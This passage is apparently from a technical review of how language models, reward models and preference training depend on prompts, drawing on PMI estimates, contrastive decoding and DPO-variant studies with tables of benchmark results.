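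Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replaced fine-tuning with a few labelled examples in the prompt, shown once with the inputs and once with the inputs blanked out. This method could be run on both a base model and its tuned counterpart. They call the estimates quite stable because the averages hardly differed between sets of examples. But for individual items, the estimates from different sets had an average correlation of only 0.55, and 23% of the correlations were below 0.3.

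### Choosing answers by PMI

Holtzman's group used PMI to answer multiple-choice questions. When a question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, a language model may assign most of the probability to *bathtub*. If the listed answer is *whirlpool bath*, its probability is then low, and a wrong option with more ordinary wording, such as *puddle*, may score higher. Dividing each option's probability by its p(y) corrects for how common the wording is.

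The table gives the percentage of right answers from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. In the column for p(y) alone, the method picks an answer without using the question.

| Test | p(y) alone | p(y given x) | Average log-probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
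| BoolQ (yes or no) | 37.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI helped most on OpenBookQA, where the most common-sounding option was usually wrong. It hurt performance on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. On both, choosing by p(y) alone beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so dividing by p(y) probably removed a useful clue. An answer with a higher PMI is therefore more strongly linked to the question, but not necessarily better.

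The BoolQ row shows why the column for p(y) alone is useful. Without the question, GPT-3 scored 62.2% at two sizes and 37.8% at two others. These figures add up to 100%, so each model gave the same answer every time. The 64.0% from PMI is only 1.8 points better than always giving the more common answer.

### The response-ranking test

Hewitt and colleagues used a comparison that requires no p(y) to explain why response-only training works. They took two pairs from the Alpaca dataset and checked whether a model gave the first prompt's own response a higher probability than the second prompt's response:

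p(y | x) > p(y′ | x)

A model that ignored its prompts would pass half the time.

| Model | Base model | After matched training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Both base models ranked responses at least as well as their tuned versions, so matched training had no visible effect on this ability. The base models did badly when they had to write their own responses, because they could then also produce non-answers, which the ranking test leaves out.

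The test probably understates how much the models depend on their prompts, because it compares total probabilities, which are lower for long responses. Suppose each token lowers a response's log-probability by 1 bit. If the right response has 300 tokens and a wrong one has 50, the right one ranks lower even if the prompt raises its log-probability by 100 bits, because its extra length lowers it by 250. For the same reason, the 3-point drop for Llama need not mean that tuning weakened the link to the prompt. Tuning on LIMA could have made some Alpaca responses more likely than others after every prompt, which would change some rankings.

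Keeping the response and swapping the prompt removes the effect of length, because the test becomes p(y | x) > p(y | x′), which compares two probabilities of the same tokens. Hewitt's table also has no figures for response-only models, although the group describes testing one. Those figures would show more directly whether training without prompts preserves the ranking.

### From two candidates to K

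van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked with many candidates instead of two. Given one true response and K − 1 random ones, a model has to find the true one. The ideal chance it should give to candidate i is

[p(yᵢ | x) / p(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(yⱼ | x) / p(yⱼ)]

Each candidate counts in proportion to 2 raised to the power of its PMI. Hewitt's test is similar to the case K = 2, but without the division by p(y), which is why length affects it. The training loss is the average of −log₂ of the chance given to the true candidate, and it yields an estimate that is never above the true mutual information on average:

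estimate = log₂ K − loss

The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits, where K is the number of candidates. A model that always identifies the true response with complete certainty reaches this limit, and a stronger link to the prompt can't raise the estimate further. The limit is 1 bit with two candidates and about 10 bits with all 1,030 LIMA responses. If a prompt contributes 0.2 bits per token to a 300-token response, the PMI is 60 bits, and a test would need at least 2⁶⁰ candidates to measure it.

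The estimate is too low even when the true value is below the limit. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, calculate that when the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. They argue that it should not count as an estimate of mutual information. They propose including some trials in which every candidate is random, so that the model has to learn how large each ratio p(y | x)/p(y) is, not only which is largest. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios then gives a much more accurate estimate.

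A better estimator can't entirely solve this problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any method that reliably gives a lower bound on mutual information, whatever the data, will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, which is about 39 bits for the 52,000 pairs in Alpaca. The paper recommends estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, as the two-model method does. This can produce larger values, but they aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds.

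### The instruction-following difficulty score

PMI has had its widest use in fine-tuning as a way to choose training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, defined an instruction-following difficulty score, which divides a response's average loss per token with its prompt by its average loss without one:

difficulty = loss(y | x) / loss(y) = 1 − (PMI per token) / loss(y)

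A score near 0 means that the prompt makes the response much easier to predict, and a score near 1 means that it hardly helps. Li and colleagues discard pairs that score above 1 as mismatched and train on the highest-scoring pairs that remain, on the theory that these contain the instructions that are hardest for a model to follow. Before scoring, they train the model for one epoch on 1,000 varied examples.

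LLaMA-7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca did better than a model trained on all of it. Three people compared responses to 100 instructions and preferred the model trained on less data 49 times and the other 26 times, with 25 ties. With 10% of another dataset, WizardLM, the result was closer, with 37 wins and 31 losses. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs did worse than training on random ones.

The best training pairs were those in which the prompt helps least in predicting the response. This is odd if fine-tuning works by teaching how responses depend on prompts, though less surprising given the response-only results. Length may be a simpler explanation. A prompt helps most with the first few tokens, so its average effect per token is smaller in a long response, and the score is closer to 1. Selecting pairs with high scores may therefore favor long responses, which judges tend to like.

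The cut-off at 1 is also a weak test for mismatched pairs. Even the wrong prompt indicates that the text is in English and that an answer is about to begin, which can lower the loss compared with no prompt. A shuffled pair could therefore score below 1. A better check would divide by the loss after another example's prompt instead.

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) examines individual tokens. Its version of the score is based on perplexity and equals e raised to the power of minus the average PMI per token (in natural logarithms). In a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, the prompt changed the log-probability of 22% of response tokens by 0.01 or less with GPT-2 as the scoring model, and of about 28% with Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. For example, in an answer about famous scientists, *Einstein* is easy to predict after *Albert* even without the question. A response made up entirely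 of such tokens would score about 0.99 and so look like excellent training data.

They also found that replacing *average* with *mean* in a request to average four numbers sharply lowered the score. Their method excludes the tokens least affected by the prompt and gives priority to pairs whose score stays steady under small random changes. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data it selected beat fine-tuning on the full dataset by up to 5.48 points on average over eight benchmarks.

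The original score is still in use. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies it to training data for Verilog, a language for designing chips, and drops every pair that scores 1 or more. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) adapts it to translation because the score measures how difficult the data is for the model that will learn from it.

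In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), selection by difficulty beat random selection on the average of six benchmarks, by 48.9 to 46.1 in one setting and 50.2 to 48.0 in another. In the first setting, the score fell by 12 points on BIG-Bench Hard but rose by 13 on GSM8K.

The score may not find the data that teach a model to follow instructions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested several selection methods, including this one, and found that they improved knowledge and answer quality but not results on IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check. Training on the full dataset gave better IFEval results. The paper concludes that following instructions depends more on covering many kinds of example than on the quality of each. Response-only training also fell short on exact requirements, so meeting them may be one ability that does need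 many matched pairs.

### Asking a model for the probabilities

All these methods need token probabilities, which the providers of most commercial models withhold. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) instead asks models to state the probabilities. In one of its datasets, people saw a word and wrote the first word that came to mind. After *shove*, 94% wrote *push*, which made up 0.05% of responses overall, so the PMI is 7.5 nats, or almost 11 bits. The model has to estimate both percentages.

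To estimate p(y | x), Woodrow and Piech list a few candidate responses and add an option called OTHER. Without OTHER, a model has to divide 100% among the listed responses even if most people would give a different one. To estimate p(y), they show the model four examples from the dataset and ask how common the response is. The table gives the rank correlations between Claude Sonnet 4's estimates and the true PMI, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

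| Dataset | True p(y) alone | Both parts estimated | Estimated p(y given x), true p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Entailment labels | −0.03 | 0.78 | about the same |

Woodrow and Piech point out that estimating p(y) was the main difficulty on the first two datasets. The first column shows a further weakness in those results, because ranking the pairs only by how rare each response was, without the word or comment that prompted it, worked better than the full method. On the emotions dataset, using the model's estimates of p(y | x) made the ranking worse than using the true base rates alone. Only the entailment result, where base rates are useless, clearly shows that the model captures how the response depends on the input.

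The method did better in a trial on student programmers. A teacher summarized each of 100 students from four snapshots of their code, and PromptNCE scored how well each summary identified that student's work. The teacher's summary scored higher than a generic one in 88.0% of comparisons, and in 73.5% when the task was to identify the student's later work. With a score based on the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the teacher's summary scored higher in only 27.3% and 18.4% of comparisons, well below chance.

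These stated probabilities describe what people do. They don't measure how much the model's own responses depend on its prompts, so they can't replace likelihoods for judging what fine-tuning has changed.

### Copied words and unlikely responses

A response that repeats its prompt has a high PMI even if the rest of it is poor. If a prompt makes each of ten copied words 500 times as likely, those words alone add about 90 bits. A model that could only copy would therefore do well on a ranking test whenever responses restate their prompts, as some in LIMA do. Leaving out tokens that also occur in the prompt would reduce the problem, but it would also exclude some words that belong in any good answer.

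The topic can also account for so much of the PMI that it hides whether a response follows the finer details of a request. The response-only model in An's thermodynamics example misplaced the keywords. That error affects only a few tokens, so it may lower the PMI by a few bits out of a hundred or more. Total PMI would therefore barely reflect the ability to follow such details, which matched pairs seem to improve. A more sensitive test would compare the response's probability after the real prompt with its probability after a prompt that differs only in the keyword placement it requires.

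PMI is also computed on responses that someone has chosen, which the model might never generate itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared likelihoods with generated answers in a related setting. They gave models a question with ten retrieved documents and measured the PMI between the question and the documents, which changes with the documents' order. The base model Llama-3-8B answered 54.0% of questions correctly with the highest-PMI order and 49.3% with the lowest, while the instruction-tuned version answered 71.6% and 71.3% correctly. With thirty documents, the base model's gap was 5 points, and the tuned model did slightly better with the lowest-PMI order. PMI was thus a poorer guide to this model's answers after tuning, which is a reason to check any change in likelihoods against the responses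 the model generates.

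## What contrastive decoding reveals about prompt use

A prompt can change a model's probabilities without visibly changing what the model writes. *Contrastive decoding* brings such differences into the text by using them to choose each token. At every step, the model computes next-token scores twice, once with the real prompt and once with a wrong or missing one. The response written so far is the same in both runs. A program then subtracts a fraction ε of the second set of scores from the first and picks the token with the highest result:

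score(v) = log p(v | x, response so far) − ε · log p(v | x′, response so far)

Here v is a candidate token, x is the real prompt and x′ is its substitute. Each step ends by appending the chosen token to the response in both runs.

Subtracting in full (ε = 1) should leave only what depends on the prompt. The style factor r in the product formula is the same for every prompt, so it appears in both sets of scores and cancels. (The formula describes whole responses, so the cancellation is only approximate for single tokens.)

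Suppose tuning has multiplied the odds of naming a capital by 1,000, as in the earlier example. The odds of a recipe are then 1:250 after the recipe request and 1:4,000 after the capital question. Full subtraction divides the first odds by the second, which gives 16:1 in favour of the recipe, the right answer.

Full subtraction also damages fluency, because much of a good sentence doesn't depend on the prompt. The table shows three invented tokens, scored with natural logarithms.

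| Token | Probability, real prompt | Probability, wrong prompt | Score, ε = 1 | Score, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word that fits the request | 50% | 1% | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| *The* | 40% | 40% | 0 | −0.64 |
| A stray word fragment | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | −7.60 |

With full subtraction, the fragment scores highest because its probability, though tiny, rose a thousandfold. A smaller ε keeps most of the ordinary score, so the fragment ranks last. Many versions also use a plausibility constraint, which excludes any token whose probability after the real prompt is below a fixed fraction, often a tenth, of the top token's.

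### Contrasting an instruction with a bad one

*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested instruction-tuned models on the 119 unseen tasks that Kung and Peng had used. It ran each model twice on each item, changing the task definition in the second run. The four substitutes were the original definition with some words removed and the rest shuffled, no definition, a single random word, and an instruction that began "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked".

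They set ε to 0.3 and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference answer. The Tk-Instruct and OpenSNI models had been trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, but T0 and Alpaca had not.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Shuffled | Empty | Random word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770M | 41.10 | 41.68 | 41.79 | 41.77 | 42.21 |
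| Tk-Instruct, 3B | 45.36 | 46.37 | 46.35 | 46.46 | 46.69 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 46.01 | 46.98 | 47.29 | 47.26 | 47.43 |
| OpenSNI, 7B | 48.05 | 48.46 | 49.04 | 49.00 | 49.47 |
| T0, 3B | 26.58 | – | 29.33 | 29.49 | 29.46 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 23.61 | – | 31.21 | 30.93 | 31.38 |

The opposite instruction worked best overall, adding an average of 1.3 points on the first four models, compared with 1.0 for an empty definition or a random word and 0.7 for the shuffled definition. The shuffled definition still contains part of the real one, so subtracting it removes some useful information. Putting the real definition alongside the opposite instruction in the second run didn't help, presumably for the same reason. The opposite instruction wasn't always best. On a second dataset, it raised the smallest model's score by only 0.2 points, while an empty definition raised it by 1.3.

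Alpaca's gain of almost 8 points is much larger than the others. Definitions also mattered most to Alpaca in Kung and Peng's tests, so it may have had the most unused information about them. But Alpaca was trained on conversational answers, and many of these tasks call for a single label. The subtraction may have made its answers less chatty, which would raise their overlap with short reference answers even if the definition didn't influence its choices any more than before.

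The classification results raise a similar doubt. In ordinary decoding, the 3-billion-parameter model often gave the same label, such as *True*, throughout a task. Subtraction made its answers more balanced. The cancellation should have this effect, since a standing preference for *True* is part of r, but correcting such a preference doesn't necessarily require a second run for every item.

More weight on the instruction can also cause errors. OpenSNI's score for working out what a word refers to fell from 51.8 to 42.5 when contrastive decoding used the opposite instruction. In one of these tasks, the model fills a blank with one of two objects from a sentence, and the task definition gives "trophy" and "suitcase" as examples. For a sentence about whether diet or exercise helps a patient process insulin, ordinary decoding gave the wrong answer, *diet*, while contrastive decoding gave *trophy*.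 Like PMI, the method favours words copied from the prompt.

The gains also vanished when Kim and colleagues sampled tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. The 3-billion-parameter model then scored 43.2 with ordinary decoding and 41.6 with the empty contrast. Their formula explains at least part of this. Where the two runs give the same scores, subtracting 30% leaves 70%, which flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are sampled more often. Other versions avoid this by scaling up the first set of scores before subtracting.

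### Leaving out a document or a system prompt

In context-aware decoding, the second run keeps the question but omits a document that contains the answer. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as (1 + α) times the first set minus α times the second. Under greedy decoding, α = 1 gives the same output as ε = 0.5.

The hardest test replaces the correct answer in each document with a random name, and the model should answer with that name. LLaMA-30B, a base model, did so for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with contrastive decoding. The larger of two instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. This model had trained on the unaltered dataset, so comparing it with LLaMA-30B doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. But it already used the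 document far better with ordinary decoding, so it had less to gain.

The second run takes less computation than the first because it doesn't process the document, as the cost formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) shows. With a document of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and a response of 100, the second run raises the total by about 11%.

Classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation, uses the same arithmetic. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to the assistant GPT4All. The first run used the real system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), which asked for something unusual, such as a sad response. The second run used the default system prompt. At the best strength, equivalent to ε = 2/3, people judged the guided response to follow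 the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. They saw almost no difference in how well the two responses addressed the user's question. The study spread 611 votes over six strengths, so the 75% figure probably comes from about a hundred votes.

The group also asked whether guidance makes a base model behave like an instruction-tuned one, as it would if tuning mainly taught a model to rely more on its prompt. They compared Falcon-7B with its tuned version and found that guidance made the base model's choices about as concentrated as the tuned model's, but on largely different tokens. Across a set of prompts, the correlation between the two models' perplexities (a measure of how hard a text is to predict) was 0.83 without guidance and 0.70 with it, so guidance made the base model less like the tuned one on this measure. We would expect such a difference from the product formula, because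 tuning adds r and guidance strengthens the prompt's effect.

Later studies found gains in more capable assistants. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) contrasted the real system prompt with a neutral one under greedy decoding. The contrast alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 3.25 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, as judged by a language model. Contrast weights above the equivalent of ε = 2/3 lowered the score slightly. Marking off the system prompt with asterisks achieved some of the gain without a second run, raising the score to 3.56.

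*SyRuP* also reports results on IFEval, which tests exact requirements without a model judge. OPAD, an earlier contrastive method, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 65.3% to 69.2%. This fully tuned model failed some requirements, as the response-only models did, but it met more of them with different decoding.

Training can remove this room for improvement. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests by using guidance with the system prompt omitted from the second run. They suggest that guidance amplifies mechanisms the model already has. After they trained the model further on pairs of better and worse responses, guidance helped little or not at all. In about a third of those pairs, the worse response answered the same user but followed a different system prompt. The training therefore rewarded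 the model for telling matched responses from mismatched ones, the same distinction that guidance relies on during decoding.

### Contrasting a tuned model with its base model

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, give both runs the same prompt and change the model. The first run uses a model after all its post-training (fine-tuning and any later stages), and the second uses its base model:

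score(v) = log p_tuned(v | x, response so far) − log p_base(v | x, response so far)

This method isolates what tuning added, whereas the other methods isolate what the prompt adds. Under the product formula, the base model's probabilities cancel, leaving log r(y) − log Z(x). This score ranks responses in the same order whatever the prompt, because Z(x) is the same for every response. Used alone, it would give every user the same reply. In practice, the prompt still affects the reply through the plausibility constraint, which allows only tokens that are likely under the tuned model given that prompt. Any prompt dependence that tuning added would also remain in the score.

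To produce training data, the group generated responses to 250,333 real user instructions with three teacher models, then trained three base models on each set. In all nine teacher-student combinations, students trained on the contrastive responses scored higher on both WildBench and AlpacaEval than students trained on the teacher's ordinary responses. With Gemma 3 27B as its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1 on WildBench when trained on contrastive responses and 48.3 when trained on ordinary ones. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate improved in eight combinations, and the MT-Bench score improved in five.

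Ichinose and colleagues conclude that the contrast suppresses knowledge from pretraining and passes on a purer ability to follow instructions. They support this with ratings from another language model, which scored the contrastive responses no higher in quality than the ordinary ones. However, a stronger assistant style could also make the responses better training data, and all three benchmarks use language models as judges, which may score that style higher.

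Testing whether tuning changed a model's use of prompts requires combining both contrasts, for instance by making the earlier four-probability comparison in both the tuned model and its base model. None of these papers reports that calculation.

### Would a fixed adjustment work as well?

Contrastive decoding may help because the second run shows how the prompt changes the scores, or it may only reduce the model's bias toward certain tokens whatever the prompt, such as common words or the label *True*. A control would replace the second run with a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, chosen on separate data and applied to every prompt. Both versions should use greedy decoding and the same plausibility constraint. If contrastive decoding still did better, the difference would have to come from information about the individual prompt.

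Two groups have run controls of this kind on models that take images as input. Several contrastive methods are meant to stop these models from describing objects that aren't there, for instance by adding noise to the image in the second run. A common test uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a chair.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that contrastive decoding mostly pushed answers towards *Yes*. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set of questions where the model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, said *Yes* too rarely, and lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on another set where the model said *Yes* too often. A crude rule that changed every close call to *Yes* reached 89.6% on the first set.

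Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, came closer to the ideal control by adding the same constant to the model's preference for *Yes* on all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant by its score on the same questions, which somewhat inflates its accuracy.

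They also tested image captions, using the share that mentioned an absent object:

| Decoding method, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2% |
| Random numbers in place of that contrast | 51.4% |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

The random numbers had roughly the same average and spread as the real contrast, and they worked better than it did. The plausibility constraint also helped without any contrast, because it makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Comparing a constrained contrastive method with free sampling can therefore make the contrast appear responsible for an improvement that greedy decoding would have given anyway.

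These results don't carry over directly to instructions. One method that Bendre and colleagues tested changes the instruction in the second run but keeps the image, so most of the image's contribution cancels. The remainder therefore contains little information about whether an object is present. *Instructive Decoding* also changes the instruction, but its tasks test instruction following.

None of the text studies described here reports the fixed-adjustment control, but Shi and colleagues' altered documents provide indirect evidence. With these documents, the model has to replace a remembered answer, which differs from question to question, with a randomly inserted name. No fixed list of bonuses could do that for thousands of questions, so LLaMA's large gain almost certainly came from information in the documents. The same argument applies to the tuned FLAN-T5 model, though its gain was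 only 4 points. The question is open for Alpaca and the other instruction-tuned models in *Instructive Decoding*.

Even if a fixed adjustment matched the contrast, that wouldn't show that the model had ignored its prompts. The right answer is *Yes* for half of the yes-or-no questions about images. If the model's scores contained no information about the image, pushing them all towards *Yes* would leave accuracy at 50%. The fixed adjustment helped because the scores did contain that information and a bias had hidden some of it. When one label is much more common than the others, however, pushing scores towards it can raise accuracy without any such information, so a test on unbalanced tasks would also need a random-response baseline.

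## Whether preference training, reward models and judges use the prompt

After fine-tuning, most assistants also learn from comparisons. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, a *reward model* learns to give a response y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). Its loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

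where y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The assistant then trains to write responses that score highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It applies the same loss to the assistant itself, with the score

R(x, y) = β · log[ p_tuned(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ]

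where p_start is the model before preference training and β is a constant.

Both scores take the prompt as input, but a model can often fit the comparisons without using it. Splitting the score into three parts shows why:

R(x, y) = c(x) + a(y) + s(x, y)

Here c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, a(y) depends only on the response, and s(x, y) depends on how well the two fit together. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes c(x). If preferred responses tend to share a feature such as length, a(y) alone can predict which responses win. Both responses normally address the prompt, so the data contain no cases in which a well-written answer to the wrong question loses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits rewards into prompt-free and prompt-related parts.

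*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the longer response wins 80% of the time. A reward model can be right 80% of the time on this dataset just by counting tokens. Counting tokens can lower the average loss only to 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so learning s(x, y) can still reduce it further. But if style identifies the winner every time, the loss can fall almost to zero without s(x, y). Once style alone puts the preferred response five points ahead, a comparison has less than 1% of its maximum effect on training.

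A model trained this way may still use its prompts. Suppose DPO only multiplies each response's probability by a style factor r(y), as in the product formula p_tuned(y | x) = p_start(y | x) · r(y) / Z(x). The DPO score is then β log r(y) − β log Z(x), and the second term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore fit the preferences through style alone while the model keeps its existing dependence on prompts. A strong enough style factor could, however, outweigh this dependence.

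### Mismatched pairs as a baseline

One training method, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses mismatched pairs to measure this general shift in style. It trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it has no second response to compare with and needs another reference point. In principle, that reference point is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model, which would require sampling new responses. KTO instead estimates it from the responses already in the training batch. It pairs each response with another example's prompt, averages log[p_tuned(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

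If training has made all assistant-style responses more likely, the increase is the same in mismatched pairs as in matched ones, and subtracting the baseline removes it. But KTO uses one baseline for the whole batch, so training can still separate good responses from bad ones by style. Under the product formula, a response's score minus the baseline is roughly log r(y) minus the batch average of log r(y), which doesn't involve the prompt. The mismatched pairs therefore provide a baseline that takes little compute, but they don't force the model to use its prompts.

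### Preference training without the images

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO depends on the images in its prompts. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that takes images as input, on 10,000 comparisons between answers to questions about images, then repeated the training with the images deleted and the questions kept. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers about images from 0 to 6 and checks them for invented details, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

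But ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could explain. Deleting images, like deleting prompts in response-only training, also doesn't directly train a model to stop using them. Wang and colleagues do show examples in which the DPO-trained model accepted a false claim about the image or guessed an answer from the question alone.

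Their remedy adds comparisons in which only the image changes. The question and the preferred response stay the same, and the model must give that response a higher score with the original image than with a random crop of less than 20% of it. Because the response is the same on both sides, a(y) cancels and the model can't use style to satisfy the comparison. Another term, the anchor, keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely during training, which can happen in DPO if the rejected response's likelihood falls faster.

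| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | Answers with invented details |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO with image comparisons | 2.50 | 48% |
| DPO with both | 2.96 | 42% |

About half of the full method's lead over DPO came from questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Some of the reduction in errors may come from the model saying less, since on another benchmark it mentioned 67% of the objects in the images, compared with 74% after ordinary DPO.

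The choice of wrong image also mattered. When the group used a different image chosen at random instead of a crop, the MMHalBench score was still 2.81, but most of the benefit disappeared on a test for invented objects in responses. Errors appeared in 40.7% of responses on that test, compared with 27.0% with crops and 44.3% with ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues explain that random images are too easy to identify as wrong. A model can reject a picture of a beach as the source of an answer about a kitchen without learning to check the details.

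### Whether DPO is blind to context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how much a model's preference depends on one part of its input. They gave models an image, a question and a helpful caption, then removed the caption and calculated

gain = [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)] − [R(x′, y₁) − R(x′, y₂)]

where x includes the caption and x′ doesn't. This combines four scores in the same way as the earlier comparison of four probabilities, so both c(x) and a(y) cancel. After training with DPO and two of its variants, the gains clustered near zero, and Ko and colleagues call the learned preferences context-blind. Models with higher gains also invented fewer objects.

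A gain near zero shows that DPO added little dependence on the caption, but not that the trained model ignores it. The image was still present, so the caption may have been redundant, like the task definitions that Kung and Peng removed while leaving the worked examples. The scores are also relative to the model before preference training. If that model already used captions well and DPO changed only its style, the product formula predicts a gain of exactly zero.

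Ko and colleagues propose C²-DPO, which trains directly for a larger gain. It also applies DPO to the input without the caption, because a model could otherwise increase the gain just by getting worse when the caption is missing. For Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 2.5% with ordinary DPO on the same captions to 1.6% with both additions. With only one addition, the share rose to 3.3% or 3.5%, depending on which was used.

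A text-only version contrasts the user's request with an empty prompt. It raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1% to 25.9%. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, the rate rose from 33.5% to 34.1%. These gains are small, and they may not come from the term that rewards use of the request, because another added term applies DPO with the request deleted, which is response-only preference training.

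### Giving reward models the wrong maths question

Shuffling prompts is easier with a reward model than with an assistant, because a researcher can change the prompt and read off the new score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. They then deleted the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with another problem's question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. "No selection" means taking a single solution without a reward model.

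| Solutions by, and reward model | No selection | Own question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama model scoring final outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama model scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |

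(The paper's table gives 64.7 for the last figure, but its four scores average 64.5.)

The reward models kept 71% to 93% of their benefit without the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and that earlier work overstated the role of understanding the question. However, a model that ignored the question would do equally well in all three conditions, and the last column shows that a wrong question removed the whole benefit for the Llama reward models and about half or more of it for the Skywork ones.

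The most likely explanation is that a solution usually repeats what the question contained. A reward model can find many mistakes from the solution alone, as with the pastry bill whose three items didn't add up to its total. The question is then largely redundant, but a model that reads it will detect when it contradicts the solution. Xu and colleagues also replaced only the numbers in the questions with random ones. On GSM8K, this changed one Skywork model's scores more than replacing the whole question did, so that model must have been comparing the numbers in the question with those in the solution.

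### True prompts against random ones

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, ran a similar test on general-purpose reward models. They scored each response with its own prompt and with four random prompts from other examples. For seven reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

They repeated the test with every response replaced by the same reply: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then came first 19% to 21% of the time. The rate had to be close to 20%, because the original prompt is no more related to a fixed reply than a random prompt is. This control confirms that the sampling was fair, but it could hardly have revealed a bias in the reward models.

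The fixed reply is more informative when the alternatives aren't random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had a language model write three related prompts that asked for something else, so chance was 25%. For five reward models, the result with the fixed reply was again near chance. For the other two, the original prompt came first 43% and 47% of the time, so these models tend to score the original prompts higher than the generated ones whatever the response is. This effect of c(x) can explain only part of their results with real responses, where the original prompt came first at least 94% of the time.

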